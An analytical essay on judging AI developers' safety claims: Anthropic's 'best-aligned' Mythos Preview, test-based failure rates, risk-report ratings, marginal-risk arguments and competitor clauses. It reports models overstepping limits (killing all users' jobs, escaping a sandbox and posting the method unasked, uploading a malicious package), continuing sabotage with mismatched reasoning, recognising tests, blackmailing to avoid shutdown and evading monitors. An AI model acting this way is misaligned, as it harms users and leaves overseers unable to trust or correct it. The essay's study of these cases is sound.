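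The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's overview page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The evaluator METR (2025) included a section on similarly safe or safer models in a template that developers can adapt for their own frameworks. No developer appears to have publicly relied on the provision yet. Outsiders might not know if one had, since developers send the justification to the AI Office and need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies.

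## Judging the claim that a model is safer than earlier or rival models

The Code's conditions apply when a developer wants an exemption. Developers also compare models when they announce them, often to tell customers that the new one is the safest yet, and they choose the comparator and the tests for these comparisons themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic made such a claim about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills that it released only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests, describes it as the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended. Anthropic also wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

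### How a better-behaved model can be more dangerous

Anthropic explains this with the example of a mountain guide. A careful expert may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because clients hire the expert for harder climbs. For an AI system, the expected harm is

$$H = N \times p \times s,$$

where $N$ is the exposure, counted as the number of occasions on which the system could fail, $p$ is the share of those occasions on which it does fail, and $s$ is the average harm from a failure. A fall in $p$ makes the system safer only if $N$ and $s$ together don't rise by a larger factor.

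Mythos Preview was so reliable that Anthropic's staff used it more widely, gave it more access and checked on it less often. It was also skilled enough to do more damage when it failed, in ways a casual observer would find harder to follow. A researcher asked one early version to stop a single test job on a shared server, and it stopped every user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. In a test, an early version was asked to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions.

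"Best-aligned" is therefore a relative claim about $p$. Anthropic also urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. That precaution reduces $N$ and $s$, so it helps even if the estimate of $p$ is wrong.

### What the reported fall measures

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports from Anthropic's chart that the failure rate on a test of destructive behaviour fell from 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The test gave each model a half-finished task that was hard to complete without side effects, put it under time pressure and left it no human to consult. Another AI model simulated the results of its actions.

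The 0.8 per cent includes more than destructive actions. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3 per cent of cases and was "ineffective" in another 0.5 per cent, meaning it gave up without looking properly for a safe solution. A model can lower its total by giving up less often, which has little to do with safety. The 31-fold improvement is also measured against Opus 4.5, the older of the two earlier models. Against Opus 4.6, it is about tenfold.

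A second test started from real coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive. Anthropic cut each session off just before that action and had each model continue. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Opus 4.6 acted destructively 40 to 48 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 18 to 25 per cent, depending on which model's sessions the test used. These rates are high because every session had already gone wrong once, so they don't show how often either model fails in ordinary work. But the improvement in this more realistic setting was only about twofold.

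Suppose the new model gets 100 times as many chances to fail as the old one did.

| Comparison | Fall in the failure rate | Number of failures at 100 times the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, simulated test | 31-fold | 3 times as many |
| Opus 4.6, simulated test | 10-fold | 10 times as many |
| Opus 4.6, real coding sessions | About 2-fold | About 50 times as many |

If each failure also did three times as much harm, the expected harm would rise about tenfold even on the most favourable comparison. The factor of 100 is only an example. A reviewer would need the real figure, which the developer can estimate from its usage logs.

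Checking a system against an absolute limit requires knowing how often it meets risky situations as well as how often it fails in them. Suppose the maintenance agent behaved as Mythos Preview did in the simulated test, and every destructive action caused a serious accident. If the agent met 1,000 comparable situations a year, it would cause 3 accidents, or 30 times the plant's limit. The operator would have to keep such situations to about 33 a year to meet the limit.

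### Failures the tests can miss

A test built from an old model's mistakes tends to make its successor look safer than it is. Suppose the old model fails in 100 kinds of situation, and the developer uses all of them to train and test the new one. If the new model still fails in 10 of these and also in 90 others that nobody has thought of, the test will show a 90 per cent improvement even though the new model fails in as many kinds of situation as the old one. Anthropic acknowledges a bias of this type in its automated audit, because some scenarios continued real sessions in which earlier models had misbehaved. It doesn't think the bias was large, since some of those sessions came from early versions of Mythos Preview itself.

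An improvement on nearly every measure can also hide a serious weakness on one. Outside testers gave Opus 4.6 and two early versions of Mythos Preview records of AI research in which an agent had already begun to sabotage the work, to see whether they would continue. The Mythos Preview versions continued the sabotage in 12 and 7 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning did not match its actions in 65 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent for Opus 4.6. Multiplying these figures gives a covert sabotage rate of roughly 5 to 8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 0.15 per cent for Opus 4.6, at least a 30-fold increase. The test is artificial, because a model would rarely be placed partway through sabotage it had not started. The testers found no case of Mythos Preview sabotaging research without such a prompt.

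Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. From signals inside the model, Anthropic estimates that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Let $a$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it behaves perfectly in all of those. The measured failure rate is then

$$p_{\text{measured}} = (1-a)\,p.$$

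With $a$ at 0.29, the true rate is 1.4 times the measured one, which is a small correction. The correction becomes large if the model recognises nearly all the tests for the worst behaviour and few of the others. Recognition can also distort a comparison. If two models both fail 1 per cent of the time in real use, but the first recognises 10 per cent of tests and the second 50 per cent, their measured failure rates will be 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, and the second will appear 44 per cent safer.

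Anthropic checked whether the model behaved better because it recognised it was being tested, by suppressing the internal signals associated with that recognition. Misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly through cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The company relies more on records of real internal use, where there is no test to recognise, but ordinary work contains few of the extreme situations that matter most.

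Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model's real behaviour worse. In a later review of security incidents, Anthropic was most concerned about one in which a newer model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. It still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited the record to make it more obvious that the setting was real.

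Rare failures are the hardest to find. Before allowing staff to use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic held a 24-hour review with about a dozen kinds of test. The review didn't catch the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only in monitored use. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the company's August 2026 Risk Report by the blogger thezvi, describes an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2 per cent chance of including one. Anthropic found the incidents in a retrospective review begun after similar events at OpenAI.

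### From "very low" to "low"

Since 2025, Anthropic has also published absolute ratings of the risk from its models' misaligned behaviour. It published a pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) with an internal review and an independent review by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) accompanied the release of Mythos Preview.

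| Date | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions by models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

In April the risk went up but the rating remained "very low", so that rating covers a range of risk levels. thezvi observes that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". Without a number for $L$, a reviewer can't work out how much more exposure the model could have before the rating should change.

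The scope also changed, so the ratings do not measure the same quantity. The February threat model included innocent mistakes in especially high-stakes situations. The April one excluded "honest mistakes", although an accident at the plant does the same damage whether or not the agent intended it. It also covered only the model's use inside Anthropic, because the model was not on general release.

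The harm Anthropic rates is itself partly relative. Anthropic is most concerned about actions that could make a later global catastrophe much more likely, for example by 50 per cent or more. A 50 per cent increase adds one percentage point if the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 2 per cent, and ten points if it is 20 per cent. Anthropic does not specify the starting chance, so two readers can accept the same rating and still disagree tenfold about the added risk.

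In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its detailed arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. That is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, but it means a change in the rating can reflect a change in the evidence, the models or both.

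*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, describes how the company discovered an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make known chemical and biological weapons. The company then raised its February rating for that risk from "very low" to "low". The error in the February rating came from the gap in the filters rather than the model's own behaviour, and no comparison between models would have exposed it.

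### The evidence behind the words

The April assessment rests on the judgments that Mythos Preview probably wouldn't attempt serious sabotage and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop it if it did. Anthropic considered six routes to disaster, such as hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models and copying itself to an outside computer. It listed 21 reasons why these routes were unlikely to succeed, and rated 11 "moderate", 10 "weak" and none "strong".

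Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong case if they are independent. But the two judgments could fail together, like the backup programs that Knight and Leveson tested, because a model that can hide its intentions from testers may also be able to hide its actions from monitors.

Anthropic answers that current models are bad at acting covertly. In one of its tests, Mythos Preview sometimes completed a secret side task without detection even while writing out long reasoning. No earlier Claude model had managed this, but Mythos Preview's success rate was still low. This inability to act covertly is the first claim in the August report, and thezvi notes that Anthropic admits many of the other claims would fail without it. A reviewer should therefore put more effort into checking this claim than any other.

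The August report also breaks the risk into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind $i$, it multiplies the probability $P_i$ that the misalignment occurs, the harm $h_i$ it would then cause, and the fraction $u_i$ of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} P_i\, h_i\, u_i.$$

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low, and safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe |
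| Unknown, in many situations | Very unlikely, but safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work |
| Unknown, in rare situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence, and safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe |

thezvi accepts the sum as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a number. The breakdown is still useful, because it lets a critic attack a particular term. thezvi's main target is the claim about safeguards in the second row, because misalignment that is widespread and still unknown must already have escaped detection.

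Anthropic has tested some of these methods in four exercises, training models to misbehave and then checking whether its auditors would notice. They caught the problem in the first three. In the fourth, the model inserted bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this, but the company's monitoring of everyday use detected it. Even if the exercises were typical of real misalignment, three successes out of four are compatible with a true detection rate for the audits anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

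Monitoring can also miss misbehaviour. By August, Anthropic's system used one set of AI monitors to flag suspicious behaviour and a second stage to discard false alarms before people reviewed about 50 cases a week. thezvi reports that the second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold but, in two of the tests, also discarded most of the genuine cases. Low counts of misbehaviour, such as the April figure of fewer than 2 clearly dishonest actions per million completions, therefore include only what the monitors caught.

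METR reviewed the February report and found that the section on automated research, which covers the risk of AI speeding up AI development, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", mainly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all of research and development. The rating may have been right, but a safety case also needs to show reviewers how the evidence leads to it.

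The August report came closer to providing one. It used a test of how often a model could diagnose the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had solved. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. A reviewer can question that threshold, but can also check how close the models are to it. Anthropic could no longer measure improvement with its older tests, and Axios quotes its admission that it was less confident in its assessment than before.

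A public claim about the "safest model we have released" leaves out internal models such as Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release but uses heavily for coding and other work inside the company. This omission matters because an internal model can have wide access to the systems that build its successors.

### Comparing rival companies' models

Customers and regulators would also like to know which company's models are safest. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, illustrates why comparing well with rivals may not be enough. At launch, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the system card, Anthropic reported that it behaved better than other developers' models but slightly worse than the company's own earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was also the model in the malicious-package incident.

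A developer's safety tests may favour its own models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI addressed this by running their own tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own, but had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more errors.

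Neither company did better on everything, and the ranking on accuracy depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a wrong answer. If one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 30 wrong, both are wrong in a third of their answers. The first model makes fewer errors but leaves 60 more questions unanswered. The companies also switched off some external safeguards, so the results describe the models rather than the products people use. Both companies have since replaced those models.

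Shared tools make such comparisons easier to repeat. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, uses one AI model to play the users and tools in a scenario and others to score the tested model's behaviour. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic ran 362 investigations on each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 conducted them, and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored them, which reduces the risk of bias towards models from the same company. An early version of Mythos Preview had the best or nearly the best results on measures including deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse.

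However, the Claude models also said more often than their rivals that they might be in a test, which could make them look safer than they are, by the formula for measured failure rates. The sample of 362 investigations is also small for measuring rare harms, because a model that passed them all could still fail in up to 0.8 per cent of similar cases by the $3/n$ rule. And the scenarios are public, so they can end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic keeps its larger internal set private for this reason, but then outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

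A ranking of models can't reveal a fault they all share, so even the best model in the industry could have one. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in 2025 that models from across the industry, including Claude, sometimes misbehaved in simulated high-stakes situations, for example by blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. Their 2026 update adds cases in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled records to influence later results. The researchers built these scenarios to provoke failures, so the results show that rival models can share a fault but don't estimate how often it appears.

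The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade AI companies, combines a ranking with a fixed scale. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic ranked first of seven companies with a C+, but no company received more than a D for its plans to prevent human extinction or a similar disaster. A ranking alone would have shown only that Anthropic was ahead. The index grades companies' practices, largely from public documents and survey answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails, and companies that publish more give the graders more to credit. A letter grade, like the word "low", also doesn't set a limit on harm.

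### Questions for a "safest yet" claim

Suppose a vendor offers the plant a new version of the maintenance agent as its safest yet, with 90 per cent fewer serious accidents per action. The operator could ask:

- **What is the comparator's own accident rate?** If the old version caused 5.2 accidents in a million actions, the new one causes 0.52, which is still more than five times the plant's yearly limit.
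- **What counts as a failure?** If the score also counts jobs that the agent abandoned, part of the improvement may come from finishing more work.
- **Where did the test cases come from?** The vendor should report results separately for situations that it didn't use in training and that didn't come from the old version's known mistakes.
- **How much more will the new version do?** With ten times as many actions, it would be back to 5.2 accidents a year. If the crew also stops checking its work, the accident rate per action may rise.
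- **How bad could one failure be?** An agent with access to every valve in the plant can cause a worse accident than one that can reach a single line, even if it fails less often.
- **Could the agent tell that it was in a test?** The vendor should compare the test results with records from monitored use, and state how many planted failures the monitors caught.
- **Which version does the claim cover?** An update, a new tool or a different set of instructions can change the agent's behaviour, so the test results may not apply to the version that the plant will run.
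- **What result would make the vendor withdraw the agent?** A vendor who can name a number, and an outside body that will check it, has begun to make an absolute claim.

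## Judging the argument that competitors would pose the risk anyway

A vendor whose agent exceeds the plant's safety limit may argue that rejecting it would achieve nothing, because the plant would instead buy the leading rival's agent, which would cause 9 serious accidents a year rather than 5.2. Some frontier AI developers make a similar argument about catastrophic risk. They say others will build similar models regardless, so one company's restraint would change little and might let a less careful company take the lead.

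This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other systems would pose without it:

$$M = H_{\text{with}} - H_{\text{without}}.$$

Here $H_{\text{with}}$ is the expected harm if the developer goes ahead, and $H_{\text{without}}$ is the expected harm if it holds back and everyone else responds. For the vendor, $M$ is 5.2 − 9, or 3.8 fewer accidents a year, if the plant would otherwise buy the rival agent. If the plant would keep its human crew instead, $M$ is 5.2 − 0.08, or about 5.1 more accidents a year. The agent is far over the limit in both cases. People have already accepted the risk of a reference system, but the vendor's argument works even if nobody has accepted the rival agent's risk.

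### Six developers with no marginal risk

Suppose six developers each add an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.99^6 \approx 5.9\%.$$

What one developer can do about this depends on how the others respond.

| What happens | Total yearly chance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All six carry on | 5.85 per cent | None |
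| One withdraws and nobody replaces it | 4.90 per cent | 0.95 points lower |
| One withdraws and an equally risky developer replaces it | 5.85 per cent | None |
| One withdraws and a developer twice as risky replaces it | 6.80 per cent | 0.95 points higher |
| All six halve their risk | 2.96 per cent | 2.89 points lower |

If an equally risky developer would replace any that withdrew, each of the six can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero. Together they still pose a 5.9 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, or about 45 per cent over ten years. A regulator who approved every developer with a small marginal risk would approve all six.

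Marginal risk also shrinks as the rest of the industry becomes more dangerous. If no one would replace it, a developer with a risk of $p$ adds $p(1 - P)$, where $P$ is the chance that the others cause a catastrophe. At $p = 1$ per cent, the developer adds 0.95 percentage points if five rivals each pose a 1 per cent risk too, but 0.5 points if the others together pose a 50 per cent risk. Shared faults also reduce marginal risk. If all six models would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk is only 1 per cent, but removing any one model would not reduce it.

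### Anthropic's promise and its exception

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a developer can move from an absolute promise to one that depends on its competitors. In the first version, in September 2023, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the promise and said that if the required safeguards weren't ready, the company would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. The promise was absolute in form, although Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable".

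Anthropic's promise to restrict itself always had an exception, whose wording Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because Anthropic's addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic put this clause in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

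Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the promise. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Its main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

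Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. For example, the research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". These are reasons to doubt that the old promise could be kept, but they don't show that the risk is acceptable without the safeguards. In the nuclear industry, an operator who couldn't build an essential safeguard would not get permission to run the reactor.

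### The rules in version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (effective 8 July 2026) defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" means that a company relying on this argument has to show that its rivals' risks would remain if it held back, not merely that rivals exist.

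In every Risk Report, the policy requires Anthropic to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited.

The second step applies if Anthropic finds that the risk from such systems across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then also describe:

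- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- any benefits of keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision. If marginal risk plays a major role in it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also oversees the policy, must both approve the report.

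These rules stop a small marginal risk from concealing a large absolute one, which is an improvement on comparing Anthropic only with its rivals. But Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is "high" and whether marginal risk played a "major role", and neither term has a numerical threshold. Although the company can pause whenever it thinks it should, no stated level of absolute risk requires it to if competitors carry on.

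Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean that a model passes the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
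| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither commitment to delay covers the case that prompted the rewrite, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. The first commitment also lapses when a rival catches up, even though a second dangerous model makes the world less safe. If all companies but one adopted the second commitment, the one holdout would release the others from it.

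The first commitment may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably hadn't met it. If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, its duty to delay depends on whether it has clear evidence that no rival is close. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so such evidence may be very hard to get.

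### The case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He argues that promising to pause unilaterally was never a good idea, largely because of a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that a risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it strengthened its protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at that point would probably look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

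The old promise also distorted the company's assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which would have badly hurt the company with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he describes enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds. Any absolute limit has this problem if the company it restricts also does the measuring. Having an outside body do the measuring would relieve much of that pressure without removing the limit.

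Critics often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the developers would be better off if they all held back, but each gains by going ahead. Karnofsky rejects this model because some companies not far behind the leaders would see any pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit one player's restraint. The disagreement is about whether those companies would prefer a pause that bound everyone, and whether anyone could enforce one. If they wouldn't prefer it, another company's pause is unlikely to persuade them, and only a government could make them stop.

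Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather the company be honest about this than make a promise it wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on its exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic still has that incentive under version 3.4, because a small marginal risk can still help to justify going ahead, but it now has to disclose more of its reasoning.

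Williams and Freund still worry that, without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risk. They argue that reporting high risk won't alarm the public as much as a pause would, and that other companies may weaken their commitments without adding comparable transparency. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. If the problem is collective action, they argue, the company should push harder for regulation.

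They also note that the starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors fell short. Now it begins with weaker ones and will add the stronger ones only if competitors do so or if Anthropic has a clear lead. This means the weaker safeguards stay in place when nobody knows what competitors are doing, whereas the old policy would have kept the strong ones.

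### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other developers had written similar conditions into their frameworks by 2025, though with different safeguards against abuse.

| Framework | How other developers or existing tools enter | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable ones | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public acknowledgement, and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's |
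| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones | The clause sets no specific test |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | A model reaches the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | The outcome must be one that people couldn't achieve with existing tools without generative AI |

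OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to check, because it requires OpenAI to confirm what the rival did and make a public statement. It also prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum standard for everyone else. "No meaningful increase in overall risk" is also a marginal test, so all six developers in the example could pass it if each was replaceable.

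Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. This is true of protecting model weights if a rival gives away an equally dangerous model, but less true of preventing a model from sabotaging its own developer, which reduces risk whatever other companies do.

Meta's definition of the risk includes the comparison. That is reasonable when the comparison is with old tools, since a model that only repeats a library book adds little danger. But if "uniquely" also covers comparison with rivals' models, two companies with equally dangerous models could each conclude that neither model reaches the highest level. Companies revise these frameworks often, so a reviewer needs to check the clause in the version that applies to the model.

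### Does it make no difference?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a lunch of 100 beans. At first, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. Later the bandits become uneasy about this, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but each bandit still takes 100 beans and everyone still goes hungry. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if the share is too small to notice.

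This answers a developer who argues that its contribution is too small to matter, but not one who argues that somebody else would take its place. If another bandit were waiting to take every bean the first left, the villagers would lose their lunch either way. Glover treats that argument separately, and suggests looking at an act's side effects before accepting that it makes no difference. Refusing to take part may influence others, and taking part may make it easier for them to join in.

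For a developer, the side effects can decide the question. Suppose that a company's withdrawal has a probability $q$ of leading to an agreement that cuts the total yearly risk to 1 per cent. Otherwise, a developer twice as risky takes its place and the total rises to 6.80 per cent. Withdrawing reduces the expected risk if

$$1q + 6.80(1-q) < 5.85,$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 16 per cent. If the replacement were no riskier than the company that withdrew, any chance of an agreement would be enough. Karnofsky evidently thinks that the chance is low today, but nobody has measured it, and a company that wants to continue has an interest in estimating it as low.

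Anthropic's strategy assumes that developers influence one another. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that rival companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. He calls this a "race to the top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic's success also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei's position isn't contradictory, because rivals may copy an easy safeguard and still ignore a pause that would set them back. But a developer that takes credit for influencing its rivals can't assume without evidence that its restraint would have no effect on them.

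Some people would refuse to take part whatever the result. Glover discusses a principle he associates with the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me. A developer who followed it would stop even if another company took its place. The usual objection is that this puts the developer's own moral innocence ahead of other people's safety, especially if the replacement is more dangerous.

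American negligence law offers a different test, in which common practice is often good evidence of reasonable care but doesn't set the standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale. Neither had a working radio receiver, with which its crew could have heard storm warnings in time to take shelter. Most tug owners at the time didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand, writing for a US appeals court, held the tugs liable because suitable sets were cheap and reliable, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

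The ruling counts against a developer's argument that its safeguards are as good as anyone else's. If a better filter or monitor is available at a reasonable cost, a developer isn't excused from using it because rivals don't. Defenders of marginal reasoning can reply that a radio protected a tug's own barges whatever other tugs did, whereas a pause protects nobody if a rival takes over the work. This is a good reply for pausing, but not for safeguards that make a company's own model less dangerous. In the example, halving one developer's risk lowers the total from 5.85 to 5.38 per cent even if the other five change nothing.

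Anthropic's more practical reply is that a careful developer who falls behind can no longer do safety research. This is a claim about benefits, which the company must set out under the four disclosures. A reviewer could ask which research needed a frontier model, whether rivals adopted the results, and how much competition from Anthropic sped up other developers. Without answers to these questions, any company could use the argument to justify any level of risk.

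### Limits that bind every developer

The reasoning about replacement loses much of its force if the same limit applies to everyone. To keep the combined yearly risk of six developers at 1 per cent, each would have to stay below

$$1 - 0.99^{1/6} \approx 0.17\%.$$

Regulators divided the allowance for Concorde in much the same way. If a seventh developer joined, each share would fall to 0.14 per cent. Nobody can measure an AI model's risk that precisely, so the proposals made in 2026 mostly limit the pace of development or give somebody the authority to stop it.

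In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. As quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asks the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would provide the means to set a limit, but the letter does not ask for a particular one. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the laboratories to negotiate a shared framework for pacing that third parties could verify, without waiting for legislation.

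Amodei had called for a slowdown that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and in November he proposed what a law might contain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models.

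The power to block comes closest to an absolute limit, because it would apply whatever competitors did. Somebody would still have to define "unacceptable", and Lifland expects disputes over individual models to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but supports the power anyway because companies are worse judges of their own activities. The waiting period is much easier to enforce, but it limits speed rather than harm, since a dangerous model will still be dangerous after 90 days unless people have used the time to make it safer.

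Anthropic has begun to act on some of this alone. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A leading developer can therefore hold back without waiting for its rivals, at least briefly.

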